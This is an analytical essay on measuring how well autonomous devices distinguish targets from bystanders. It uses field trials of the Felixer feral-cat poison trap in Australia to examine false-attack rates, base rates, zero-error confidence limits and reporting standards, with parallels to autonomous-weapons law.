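# Testing whether autonomous weapons can tell targets from bystanders: lessons from field trials of predator-control devices

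## How mistaken attacks are counted, in traps and in weapons

Some pest-control devices kill certain animals and spare others with no person present to make the choice. A sensor detects an animal, a program or simple mechanism compares the signal with a description of the pest, and the device attacks if they match. The Felixer, an Australian machine, sprays poison onto feral cats in this way. *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots* (van Wynsberghe and Donhauser, 2017) describes COTSbot, an underwater robot developed by Matt Dunbabin of Queensland University of Technology that finds crown-of-thorns starfish by visual recognition and injects them with a toxin. Biologists who test such devices in the field want to know how often the devices attack the wrong species.

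Armed forces use autonomous weapons, which go through much the same steps. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A US Department of Defense directive, updated in January 2023, defines the term in nearly these words (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). In September 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations arms treaty, agreed on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Italy's disarmament delegation (2026). Their wording is close to the American definition but adds that the system can attack in a way that causes loss of life.

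These definitions are broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the American definition covers landmines, missile interceptors and purely mechanical devices, and arguably even a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. They think this is too broad for most legal and military purposes. The breadth does no harm when counting errors, because the same arithmetic applies to a landmine, a drone and a cat trap. The United Nations definition is also based on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, before the group of experts adopted it, the chair put on record that they had considered proposals to define these weapons by their purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

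The rule of distinction in the law of war allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states the rule, and Article 41 also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves. Wood (2026) explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that a commander may still strike a military target knowing that civilians will die, provided that the commander keeps the harm as low as feasible and that it is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

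For the purposes of distinction, an attack is mistaken if the machine selects a farmer, or the farmer's tractor, as the thing to hit. If a missile destroys a tank and kills a farmer standing beside it, the attack hit a target, and the farmer's death raises a separate question of proportionality.

### The four outcomes of an encounter

An encounter, or pass, is one occasion on which an animal, person or object comes within the device's sensing range and the device classifies it. The operator declares beforehand what the device may attack. Anything that fits that declaration is a target, and anything else the device may encounter is a non-target. The table lists the four possible outcomes of an encounter and each one's share of all encounters, using three symbols that the next paragraph explains.

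| | Device attacks | Device spares |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Correct attack: ph | Missed target: p(1 − h) |
| Non-target | Wrong attack: (1 − p)f | Correctly spared: (1 − p)(1 − f) |

The base rate, p, is the share of all encounters that are with real targets. The hit rate, h, is the share of target encounters in which the device attacks, and the false-attack rate, f, is the share of non-target encounters in which it attacks. Both rates include attacks the device would have made if armed, and attacks that miss, such as when it fires at a cat and the poison lands in the grass. In medical testing, h corresponds to a test's sensitivity, f to its false-positive rate and p to the prevalence of the disease.

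The hit rate and the false-attack rate need to be reported together, because a trap that never fires has a false-attack rate of zero and a trap that fires at everything has a perfect hit rate. Between those extremes, designers usually have to trade one rate against the other. Requiring a closer match before the device fires spares more bystanders but also lets more pests walk past.

A fourth measure, the wrong-target share, is the share of all attacks that fall on non-targets. To derive it, suppose that a device has N encounters. Of these, pN are with targets, and the device attacks in phN of them. The other (1 − p)N are with non-targets, and the device attacks in (1 − p)fN of them. Dividing the wrong attacks by all the attacks makes N cancel out, which leaves:

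wrong-target share = (1 − p)f / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The top of the fraction is the chance that an encounter is with a non-target and ends in an attack. The bottom adds the chance that an encounter is with a target and ends in an attack. It helps to rearrange this as a ratio of wrong attacks to correct ones:

wrong attacks / correct attacks = ((1 − p) / p) × (f / h)

The first factor describes what passes the device, and the second describes how the device responds to it. A machine can therefore have a much higher wrong-target share than in its trial, even if it responds exactly as it did there, because targets are scarcer in the new place. At a site with no targets, every attack is wrong, however small f is.

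The wrong-target share rises when pest control works. As a trap removes cats from a reserve, cats make up a smaller fraction of the animals passing it, so p falls. The share can rise even if the trap kills as many native animals a month as it did at the start. A manager who watched only this share would think the device was getting worse.

### When the error rates themselves change

Anyone who knows h and f can use the formula to calculate the wrong-target share for a new base rate without running another trial, as long as h and f have stayed the same. A context shift, which is a change in place, season, species or behaviour between the trial and the use, can alter both rates.

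One reason is that f is an average over different kinds of bystander. If a share w₁ of the non-target encounters is with one kind, which the device attacks at rate f₁, and a share w₂ is with another, which it attacks at rate f₂, then

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

and so on for as many kinds as the place contains. A site where lookalikes are common will have a higher f even if the machine treats each kind exactly as before.

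Wood gives a closely matching military case. Some anti-tank weapons detect vehicles by their sound or ground vibrations, and heavy construction or farm machinery can set them off. If such a weapon almost never reacts to passenger cars, a trial on a road with only cars would give a very low false-attack rate, but testers could infer very little from it about a district full of bulldozers. To predict false attacks there, they need a separate rate for bulldozers, which they can get only by exposing the weapon's sensors to bulldozers.

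### Errors per encounter, per attack, per day and per area

Reports of mistaken attacks divide by different things, and the resulting figures are easy to confuse. The number to start from is the expected number of wrong attacks:

expected wrong attacks = non-target encounters × f

A hypothetical device that wrongly attacks one in every hundred non-target animals that pass it would make an average of one wrong attack every ten nights at a site where ten such animals pass each night. At a site where two hundred pass each night, it would average two wrong attacks a night.

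The number of errors per non-target encounter, f, is the right figure for comparing two designs, or two versions of the same software, provided that both face a similar mix of animals. It is hard to obtain because somebody has to count the encounters in which nothing happened. The number of errors per attack, the wrong-target share, is easier to obtain because a complete list of carcasses is enough. Managers and regulators can use it to see what proportion of the killing is wasted or harmful, but they can't calculate f from it because the list omits the animals that the device spared.

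Errors per day of operation show what losses to expect while the device stands in a given place. They depend on the traffic there as much as on the device, so a poor trap in an empty desert can look safer than a good one beside a waterhole. Errors per area searched suit machines that move, such as COTSbot on a reef or a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it detects a target. Unlike a fixed trap, a moving machine creates encounters by searching, so doubling its search speed would roughly double its wrong attacks per day but leave the number per square kilometre about the same, if its sensors worked equally well at the higher speed.

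Biologists protecting a rare species may also care about the danger to a single animal that lives near the device and passes it repeatedly. If each pass carries the same independent risk f of a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one attack in n passes is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is one in a hundred, that chance reaches one half after 69 passes. Real errors are probably spread less evenly. An animal of unusual size or gait may trigger the sensors nearly every time while its neighbours never do, in which case the average rate understates the danger to that animal and overstates it for the rest.

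Under the law of war, legality also depends on more than the error rate. According to Wood, whether a use of an autonomous weapon breaches the principle of distinction depends on whether the attacker expects civilians in the area, whether the weapon is expected to mistake them for targets, whether another weapon would reduce the harm, and whether the harm is excessive for the advantage gained. The first two factors correspond roughly to the two terms of the multiplication above. Wood concludes that the possibility of hitting a bulldozer does not make an anti-tank weapon unlawful in itself, and adds that a reliable system's errors will be fairly predictable. That seems right for vehicles with stable signatures, as long as someone has measured how often the weapon mistakes lookalikes for targets. It is much less certain for people. Human Rights Watch, one of the critics Wood is answering, has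 argued that autonomous weapons would have great and perhaps insurmountable difficulty telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

### What the decisions are scored against

To calculate these rates, testers need ground truth, an independent record of what was really there, to compare with the device's decisions. In many wildlife trials that record is a photograph. Biologists can also run a device in photo-only mode, placing it in its real setting without the poison so that it records which animals it would have attacked. Someone then identifies the species in each picture.

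For a trap, the animal's species is usually enough to show whether an attack was mistaken, because its status as a target doesn't change. Targets in war can change status. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army uses for a time to carry soldiers, and that returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus would look the same in a photograph taken during either period. For this reason the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It also wants them to prohibit any weapon whose target profile, the description that triggers an attack, represents people, since a soldier can change status within seconds by surrendering. Ground truth for a weapon therefore has to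 record the status of the person or object at the moment of the attack, not just a label such as "soldier" or "bus".

Even if the record were perfect, the false-attack rate would not measure the rate of war crimes. Commanders are judged legally on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, and Article 41 protects people who *should be recognized* as out of the fight. Wood gives the example of a pilot strafing a trench, who can see far less of the wounded than an infantryman clearing it and is held to a different legal standard. An attack on a wounded man may therefore be lawful even though the table counts it as wrong. Conversely, an attacker who fires blindly into a village and happens to hit only fighters has broken the law, but the table would show no wrong attack.

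A device can also be right by luck. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a combatant who sees staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The person is a civilian, but the charity also treats fighters, so the conclusion rests on a poor clue. It would still appear as correct in a table of outcomes. Devitt discusses a remedy from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that the combatant knows the person is a civilian only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

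A field trial can check something close to this, but only if it includes both targets and non-targets and the misleading clue appears with each. If testers showed a machine only civilian patients, they would never discover that it was reacting to the medical staff. Likewise, testing a cat trap only on small native animals can't show whether it is responding only to size.

### Why look at wildlife trials

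Weapons testers face all these problems, but they do much of their work in secret. Biologists publish their trials, including the number of passes and the species involved, and run them in the open among free-living animals. They also check the device's most important decision, whether to kill, against photographs that other people can examine.

Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser discuss the ethics of robots such as COTSbot, which they class as an "ecobot", a robot that plays a role in an ecosystem. They ask whether a reef might come to depend on such robots, who must maintain them, and what happens if hackers interfere or people lose control. They do not compare these robots with weapons. They also leave aside how to test a robot and how much evidence should be required to show that it meets its goal, because they say these questions arise for all robots.

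## Zero mistakes in 1,024 passes: the Felixer cat trap in the South Australian desert

Feral cats have contributed to the decline and extinction of many Australian animals. They prefer live prey and often leave poisoned meat alone, so the ecologist John Read invented the Felixer, a device that sprays them with poison. Conservation workers place the box, which is about the size of a packing crate, beside a track, fence or creek bed that cats use, where it runs for weeks on batteries and a solar charger.

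### How the original Felixer recognised a cat

*Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming “Trap”* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes the original mechanism. Four infrared lasers shine across the path in front of the box, and each measures the distance to whatever interrupts its beam. Two, the activation sensors, sit side by side at the height of a cat's body. The other two are blocking sensors, one near the ground and one 46 centimetres up, and the device does not fire if an animal interrupts either beam.

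A passing cat breaks the first activation beam and then, while still in it, the second. Only an animal more than 23 centimetres tall and 25 centimetres long can do this. A cat's back passes under the upper blocking beam, and its belly clears the lower one. Possums, koalas and wombats have shorter legs than cats, so their bodies break the lower beam. A person breaks the upper beam, which shuts the device down for 60 seconds in case a tall animal crouches and looks cat-sized.

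The program also measures the time between the two activation signals and rejects any reading outside a set range. Most cats and foxes took between 0.25 and 0.6 seconds, which corresponds to a walk of up to about one metre per second. Finally, both beams must register the animal at nearly the same distance, which means it is roughly side-on and the whole dose will land on its flank. The device takes about a fifth of a second to identify a target and fire. A camera photographs each event, but the original model used only the lasers to identify targets.

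The gel contains 12 milligrams of sodium fluoroacetate, a poison also known as 1080. A sprayed cat swallows the poison when it licks its fur clean. Its body converts the poison into fluorocitrate, which stops cells from producing energy. In a pen trial, two sprayed cats were motionless within six hours and dead within ten.

Many native animals have some protection from the poison if the device sprays them by mistake, because they have evolved a tolerance to closely related toxins in some Australian plants. Read and colleagues argue that kangaroos and wallabies are at little risk, partly because they groom less than cats. They estimate that a red kangaroo would have to swallow eight cartridges to reach the dose that kills half of such animals, but a tammar wallaby, a small species, would need less than a third of one. Because some animals tolerate the poison, a low death rate among sprayed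 animals would be poor evidence of how well the sensors work.

### Where the early version went wrong

Read and colleagues tested the sensors at five South Australian sites and recorded 1,335 events. The device correctly identified all five foxes and 54 of the 66 cats (82%). It did not classify any of 269 people, 226 vehicles, 95 brush-tailed possums or 48 burrowing bettongs (small hopping marsupials) as a target.

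The Felixer did make mistakes with other animals. It would have sprayed 11 of 62 poultry, 21 of 218 tammar wallabies, 8 of 189 kangaroos and 2 of 25 dogs. The team was running the device in photo-only mode, so no animals were harmed. On Kangaroo Island, the team deliberately tested it on chickens, turkeys and a co-author's pet dogs.

The sensor logs explained most of the errors. Many of the wallaby errors came from one installation where a rock had blocked the beam of the lower sensor, which should have prevented firing. Some kangaroos crouched below the upper beam and took more than a second to cross both activation beams. One of the two dogs was a pug with proportions like a cat's. The designers planned to make the lower sensor adjustable and to narrow the range of accepted speeds.

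These 42 errors are about 3% of the non-target events, but that average combines a rate of zero for people with nearly 18% for poultry. It also depends on how many chickens the team chose to test.

### Six weeks at Arid Recovery

The first test of whether Felixers could reduce a wild cat population took place at Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve in northern South Australia. In *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020) report setting up 20 improved units for 41 days in February and March 2018, in a fenced paddock of 26 square kilometres with about 50 cats. An adjacent paddock of 37 square kilometres, with cats but no Felixers, served as a control. The team fitted six cats with radio collars and put cameras in both paddocks. Earlier photo-only trials at the reserve had already met a permit condition, so the units were armed from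 the first day.

Moseby and colleagues had decided that the device would succeed if it fired on more than 60% of passing cats and fewer than 5% of passing non-targets. It met both criteria, firing on 33 of 43 cats (77%) and none of 1,024 non-targets. The ten cats it did not fire on had crouched or walked past at an angle, and at least three of them were sprayed on a later pass.

Setting the criteria beforehand stopped the team from choosing a standard that suited the results, but 5% was a lenient limit for this site because cats made up only 4% of the recorded passes. A device that fired on just under 5% of the 1,024 non-targets would have passed the test with about 51 wrong attacks alongside its 33 correct ones, a wrong-target share of about 61%. Testers who set a limit on the false-attack rate need to take the expected base rate into account.

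Moseby and colleagues estimate from camera sightings that the paddock's cat population fell from about 48 before the trial to 17 afterwards. Cat tracks there fell from 14 to 4 per kilometre, while those in the control paddock stayed at about eight.

### What no errors in 1,024 passes can prove

A device with a small false-attack rate can easily get through a trial without an error. If the true rate is f and the passes are independent, the chance of no errors in n passes is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance drops to 5%:

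(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. Under this rule, a trial with no errors is compatible with an average of up to three errors in repeat trials of the same size.

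The limit is about 0.3% if all 1,024 passes are treated as one group, but Moseby and colleagues' unit-by-unit records show how mixed those passes were. The limits below come from the exact formula because several of the groups are too small for the approximation.

| What passed the device | Passes | Sprayed | 95% upper limit on the false-attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 358 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Unsure | 246 | 0 | 1.2% |
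| Vehicles | 201 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Burrowing bettongs | 165 | 0 | 1.8% |
| People | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Rabbits | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Rodents | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| Goannas (large lizards) | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| Bilbies | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| All non-targets | 1,024 | 0 | 0.3% |

Moseby and colleagues write that over 1,000 animals passed the traps, but 201 of the passes were by vehicles, 30 were by people, and 246 were by subjects the team could not identify. That leaves 547 passes by identified wild animals, most of them birds. The vehicles were a very easy test for a machine meant to tell a cat from a bettong, because a car breaks the upper beam every time.

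The reserve exists partly to protect the bilby, a threatened marsupial, and a single pass is almost no evidence that the trap is safe for bilbies. In a later desert trial, reported in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024) recorded 11 wrong firings in 17,425 events, including one at a bilby.

The hit rate is uncertain too. For 33 hits in 43 passes, the Wilson score interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of about 62% to 87%. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that the method performs well even with quite small samples. The lower end of the range is just above the 60% that the team required the device to exceed. If 12 of the 246 unidentified passes were cats, the hit rate would be 33 out of 55, exactly 60%, and the device would have failed.

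### The same birds, again and again

All these limits hold only if each pass is an independent test, and the bird passes clearly were not. Two of the 20 units took 280 of the 358 bird photographs, or 78%. Moseby and colleagues explain that willie wagtails and a few other species repeatedly stood in front of the machines. Those 280 passes may have come from a handful of birds.

Suppose, for example, that ten birds each pass a trap 20 times and the trap never fires. Treating the 200 passes as independent gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the misfire rate. But suppose the result depends entirely on the bird, so that a bird with an unusual posture sets off the trap every time and other birds never do. Each bird's first pass then shows whether it sets off the trap, and the other 19 add no information. The trial has only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is 26%.

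Real cases usually lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe the similarity of results within a group by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the passes are independent and 1 if every pass by the same bird gives the same result. With m passes per bird, the effective sample size is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The divisor is the "design effect", which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses to work out how many students a study needs when students are taught in groups. In the bird example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the 200 passes to the equivalent of 19 independent passes. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to 69, which raises the zero-error formula's upper limit from 1.5% to about 4%.

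That last step is only a rough guide, because the formula for effective sample size describes the precision of an average, and the chance of seeing no errors also depends on how the errors are distributed. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), on computer security testing, gives two models with the same average rate and correlation but different chances of ever detecting a problem. It is safer to report the number of distinct animals as well as passes, and to calculate the limit both ways.

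Moseby and colleagues identified individual cats by their coat markings but did not identify individual bettongs. If the 165 bettong passes came from 30 animals, and each animal either always or never triggers the device, the trial could not rule out that nearly one bettong in ten always triggers it. All the passes also took place in one paddock, during one summer, with one design of machine, so more passes there could not show how the device would behave elsewhere.

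### Photographs, collars and the cats nobody logged

Reviewers checked each decision against a photograph from the camera inside the Felixer. They could not identify the subject in 246 of the 1,034 events in which the device did not fire, but they identified a cat in all 33 events in which it fired. This may be because an animal has to walk steadily across the front of the box to be sprayed, which also puts it in a good position for the camera. But Moseby and colleagues do not describe hiding the device's decision from the people who labelled the pictures, and they call the image from at least one firing marginal. A reviewer who knows that the device fired may be more likely to see a cat in a blurred picture.

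The team used collars and later sightings as evidence of what happened to cats after the spray. They found one collared cat dead the next day with dyed gel on its fur. They found another, badly decayed, within 550 metres of a unit that had fired on a similar cat two weeks earlier. A third died of natural causes, and the other three never walked in front of a Felixer. Of the cats that reviewers could recognise, the 16 that had been sprayed never appeared on camera again, while the six unsprayed cats kept appearing at about their earlier rate. (The paper's abstract gives the number of sprayed cats as 22, but that is the total for both groups.) A shooter then killed the 19 cats left in the paddock, and none matched a cat that the devices had photographed and sprayed.

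An animal that never trips a sensor leaves no record in the device's log, so the team placed a separate camera about three metres from each unit. These cameras recorded ten cats that the Felixers had not. Moseby and colleagues think these cats approached the device but avoided walking in front of it. If they count as encounters, the hit rate drops from 77% to 62%.

Neither set of cameras recorded every cat visit, but biologists can estimate the total from the overlap between them. The separate cameras recorded 29 visits, and the Felixers had logged 19 of these, or about two-thirds. If the Felixers logged the same fraction of all visits, their total of 44 (one more than in the main results) implies about 67 visits. The device would then have sprayed roughly half of the cats that came near it. This estimate assumes that the two sets of cameras missed cats independently, which may not be true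 because a cat that shies away from the box could be hard for both to photograph.

The hit rate looks better than it is if some cats pass the trap unlogged. Unlogged bettongs were not fired at, so leaving them out raises the false-attack rate only slightly, if at all. Missing encounters therefore can't account for the reported zero, as long as every firing is recorded. The log also omits later harm, such as an eagle eating a poisoned cat.

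### Who ran the trials

Read and colleagues declared in 2019 that the company Ecological Horizons had invented the Felixer and held its patent. One of the co-authors worked for Applidyne, the engineering firm that designed and built it. In the Arid Recovery paper a year later, Moseby and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest, although Read listed Ecological Horizons as one of his two addresses and the acknowledgements state that Applidyne made the traps under his direction. The reserve wasn't independent of the researchers either, since Arid Recovery's *our staff* page names Moseby as a co-founder, together with Read, her partner.

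The 2024 declaration by Pedler and colleagues is much fuller. It states that Read founded Thylation, which develops the Felixer, and is its volunteer chief executive and a shareholder, and that Moseby holds shares through her role as a director of Ecological Horizons. Both helped to design that study and prepare the manuscript, but took no part in collecting or analysing the Felixer data and did not have final editorial control.

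None of this suggests that anyone misreported the 2018 results, and the team published enough detail for outsiders to find the weak points. But a field trial involves many small decisions that can favour a device even when everyone is honest, such as where to put it, which blurred pictures to call unsure, and whether a cat that turned away counts as a pass. Inventors can still help by telling the testers how their machine is likely to fail, without making those decisions themselves.

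American law is stricter for major weapons programmes. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of its system, except in roles they would also fill when the system is used in combat. It also bars contractors who helped develop a system from setting the criteria for collecting data and judging performance. The 2018 trial would have broken both rules if the Felixer had been such a weapon. The 2024 arrangement kept the interested authors away from the data but would probably have broken the second rule, because they helped design the study.

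### What a clean weapons test would have to disclose

Medical researchers already have a checklist, STARD 2015, for reporting how accurate a test is. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, its 30 items include how the true condition was established, whether the people reading the test were masked, how missing data were handled, and the confidence intervals. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) set out a version for tests that use AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Researchers often leave out some of the items. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 articles in a radiology journal and found that fewer than a fifth explained how unclear results were handled or printed the full table of test results against true conditions.

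An army that announces a trial with no wrong attacks should publish that full table, with a separate row for each kind of non-target, such as tractors, ambulances or people carrying tools. It should report the hit rate from the same runs and settings. It should also state how many different vehicles, people, places and days the encounters represent, how many encounters nobody could classify, and whether the observers knew the weapon's decision when they recorded what was there. Finally, it should disclose who chose the sites and the pass mark, and whether anyone changed the software or discarded earlier runs.

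Anyone could use those figures to work out how strong the claim is. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon mistakes tractors for military vehicles less than once in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 independent tractor encounters without an error. Driving one tractor past the sensors 3,000 times would not be enough, because those encounters would not be independent.

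## The same trap in Tasmania and other new places

The animals identified at Arid Recovery included no marsupial carnivores. Tasmania has three that are close enough to a cat in size, habitat or behaviour to worry conservation managers: the Tasmanian devil, the spotted-tailed quoll and the smaller eastern quoll. Rickards, Read and colleagues tested the Felixer on all three in 2020 and early 2021 (*Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, 2022). They ran it in photo-only mode at nine field sites and two wildlife parks in Tasmania, and added data on spotted-tailed quolls from a nature reserve in New South Wales.

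The sensors were triggered 6,650 times. The team discarded events caused by people, vehicles, litter or moving plants, and any they could not identify, which left 4,376 passes by known vertebrate species. Vehicles and unidentified subjects had made up more than 40% of the non-target passes at Arid Recovery, so the Tasmanian counts are a better measure of how the device responds to animals.

### Why devils failed and quolls passed

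The device would have fired on 48% of passing cats. The table shows the ten kinds of non-target for which Rickards and colleagues give figures, with their percentages converted into numbers of attacks.

| Non-target | Passes | Would-be attacks | False-attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 122 | 23.1% |
| Common wombat | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| Hare or rabbit | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 45 | 3 | 6.7% |
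| Tasmanian pademelon (a small wallaby) | 329 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Bennett's wallaby | 896 | about 9 | about 1% |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Eastern quoll | 154 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern bettong | 39 | 0 | 0% |
| Long-nosed potoroo | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| All ten | 2,540 | about 145 | about 5.7% |

The team had focused on quolls because their size and shape suggested a high risk of mistakes, but quolls had some of the lowest error rates in the trial, and the photographs suggest why. A spotted-tailed quoll weighs about as much as a cat but has shorter legs, so its body probably blocks the lower beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would, and this version of the device tolerated only a brief interruption of that beam. An eastern quoll is so small that it would probably also reach only one of the two activation sensors. Most quolls ran past with their front and back legs bunched together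 or stretched apart off the ground, while cats usually walked. Rickards and colleagues also cite an unpublished trial in New South Wales in which spotted-tailed quolls made more than 4,000 passes without a would-be attack.

Devils are much closer to cats in body shape, size and gait. A person would rarely confuse a black, heavy-headed devil with a cat in a good photograph, but the lasers don't record colour or faces. So which animals are lookalikes depends on what the sensor measures, and human testers can easily guess wrong about which bystanders are at risk.

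The device's setting may also have contributed. Operators can choose a more "aggressive" or a more "conservative" setting, and the team used the aggressive one except during one week with very few passes. They could not say whether the conservative setting would have spared more devils.

The figure for wombats is very uncertain. The device would have attacked them in three of 25 passes, which gives an exact 95% interval of 2.5% to 31%, so it might be a minor risk to wombats or a greater risk to them than to devils. Measuring a rate near 12% to within three percentage points would take about 450 independent passes. The same kind of interval for devils is about 20% to 27%, but that is too narrow if the same captive animals walked past repeatedly. The wild devils were a better sample in this respect, because only two of the 38 that the team could recognise by their markings appeared more than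 once.

### How an average hides the devils

The pooled false-attack rate for the ten kinds of animal is about 5.7%. Excluding the devils, it is 23 in 2,012, or 1.1%. A manager could not tell from either figure that the device would fire on nearly one devil in four.

The pooled rate also depends on where the team chose to work. They picked one area for its dense populations of devils and spotted-tailed quolls, and Bruny Island partly for its eastern quolls. Devils made up 21% of the passes in the table. At a site where they made up half, the false-attack rate would be about 12%, according to the formula for a mixed population with rates of 23.1% for devils and 1.1% for everything else.

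This makes a pooled pass mark easy to meet, whether by accident or on purpose. The Arid Recovery team had required a false-attack rate below 5%. The Tasmanian total is just above that, but another 400 error-free passes by eastern quolls would have lowered it to 4.9%. The device would then have met the requirement without being any safer for devils. Rickards and colleagues avoided this problem by applying a 5% threshold to each species separately. For any species above the threshold, they then examined how much poison it would take to kill an animal.

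A trial on Bruny Island shows how much results can differ within one state. NRM South's *Feral Cat Control Update* (2023) reports that five devices ran there in photo-only mode for four months. They detected more than 1,700 non-target animals without classifying any as a target, and correctly identified all 11 cats. The update lists quolls, potoroos, wallabies and birds among the non-target animals, but not devils. It concludes that the risk to native species was negligible, which is fair for the animals that live there but would be badly wrong on the Tasmanian mainland.

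Managers have since used the device mainly where devils are absent, as Rickards and colleagues recommended. Its first use in Tasmania was on Three Hummock Island, according to a media release in Tasmanian Times, *Cats Zapped on Bass Strait Islands* (2023). Keeping the device but restricting where people may use it is a sensible response to a high error rate in one subgroup.

### The harm from each mistake changes too

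An attack on the wrong animal does not always kill it, and the risk of death varies with the species. Each cartridge in the Tasmanian model held 8 milligrams of 1080. A devil weighing 2.5 kilograms, roughly the size at which young devils become independent, would have to swallow the poison from about 1.3 cartridges to get a dose that kills half of devils that size. Larger devils would need more, but Rickards and colleagues warn that smaller doses can still cause seizures and leave an animal less able to avoid cars, dogs or other devils.

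Kangaroo species differ even more in their tolerance of the poison. By the toxicity figures that Rickards and colleagues use, less than one cartridge would give a 25-kilogram eastern grey kangaroo the half-lethal dose. Pedler and colleagues calculated that a red kangaroo of the same weight in the Strzelecki Desert would need ten. If the animals groom off the gel, the device could therefore be far more dangerous to the eastern grey, even with the same false-attack rate for both species. Before anyone applies safety figures from one region to another, they need to check whether the device will fire on the local animals as often and whether those animals can survive the poison.

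### Hares in the Victorian Alps

Robley, Woodford and colleagues (2022), in *Factors affecting the use of feral cat control tools*, tested Felixers at four sites in Victoria between September 2021 and January 2022, in photo-only mode and on the conservative setting. The devices would have fired on 47 of 197 European hares (24%), and all 47 were on the Bogong High Plains, an alpine area. They would have fired on only five of 417 other non-targets (1.2%, although the printed summary gives 0.12%): three lyrebirds, a wallaby and a wombat.

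The hit rate was 47% (36 of 77 cats and foxes), and the wrong-target share was 59% (52 of 88 would-be attacks). Robley and colleagues still call the device highly target specific. That is defensible if the aim is to protect native animals, since hares were introduced to Australia. But a Felixer holds only 20 cartridges, and on a plateau full of hares it could use most of them on hares.

Robley and colleagues left location out of their statistical model because they saw no reason to assume that the devices would respond differently from place to place, but the mix of animals differed between sites. Counting hares separately made the problem visible. Broader categories can hide it. Rickards and colleagues cite national records in which Felixers had targeted almost none of 4,895 "hare/rabbits". Rabbits are smaller than hares, so the combined category will look safe wherever most of the animals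 are rabbits.

### Kangaroo Island and the Queensland rainforest

An early trial on Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, was encouraging. Six armed Felixers ran for six weeks on one farm, according to Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete*. They fired at 13 of 20 cats and at none of more than 1,300 other animals.

Later use there and in the rainforests of far north Queensland had more problems. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025), an anthropologist's account of the device's operators, reports that they began recording attacks on the wrong animals after moving it out of the desert. Felixers had fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. The original designers had expected a koala's short legs to protect it by blocking the lower beam.

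Reardon-Smith gives no number of passes, so nobody can calculate a false-attack rate from this list. The list also doesn't prove that the error rate rose. Seeing no mistakes in 1,300 passes is compatible with a true rate of 0.2%, and at that rate 10,000 further passes would produce about 20 wrong attacks. Some of the misfirings may have been rare errors that a six-week trial was too short to reveal. To tell whether the rate had risen, operators would need to know how many koalas and lambs had walked past safely.

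The ground in front of the box can also change the result, because the sensors judge an animal's height from fixed beams. Reardon-Smith watched a Queensland ranger scrape the earth repeatedly until it was level. The ranger also built an aluminium stand to keep the unit steady in soft mud, and laid artificial grass beneath it to stop heavy rain from splashing mud onto the camera and sensors. At one Victorian location, rain washed away gravel that Robley and colleagues had laid, which put the beams out of alignment. They suspected that uneven ground had caused the errors with the wombat and lyrebirds. In the Strzelecki Desert, a Felixer fired at a bilby soon after workers had dragged the track in front of the device to make footprints easier to see. The results of a trial on carefully levelled ground therefore depend partly on how well someone maintains the site.

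### The falling hit rate in the Strzelecki Desert

The Strzelecki trial lasted 30 months, longer than the six weeks at Arid Recovery, and very few non-targets set off the device. But the device fired at only 292 of 1,144 passing cats (26%), compared with 77% at Arid Recovery and 82% in the first sensor trials.

Both reserves are in the arid interior, and a change of place was probably not the main cause. Pedler and colleagues attribute the fall to software changes that made later models more cautious. The New South Wales parks service had also required them to use the conservative setting for the first 24 months. On that setting, the two laser-only models fired at 20% and 23% of cats. On the standard setting they fired at 40% and 43%, and a newer model with an AI camera fired at 44%. (The counts behind these percentages add up to more cats than the overall total, so they are approximate.)

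The extra hits came with a higher error rate. The device fired on four of 979 kangaroos (0.4%) on the conservative setting and five of 222 (2.3%) on the standard one. The ratio of the kangaroo error rate to the hit rate nearly tripled. With only nine errors in total, the size of the increase is uncertain, but an increase is what one would expect from a looser match.

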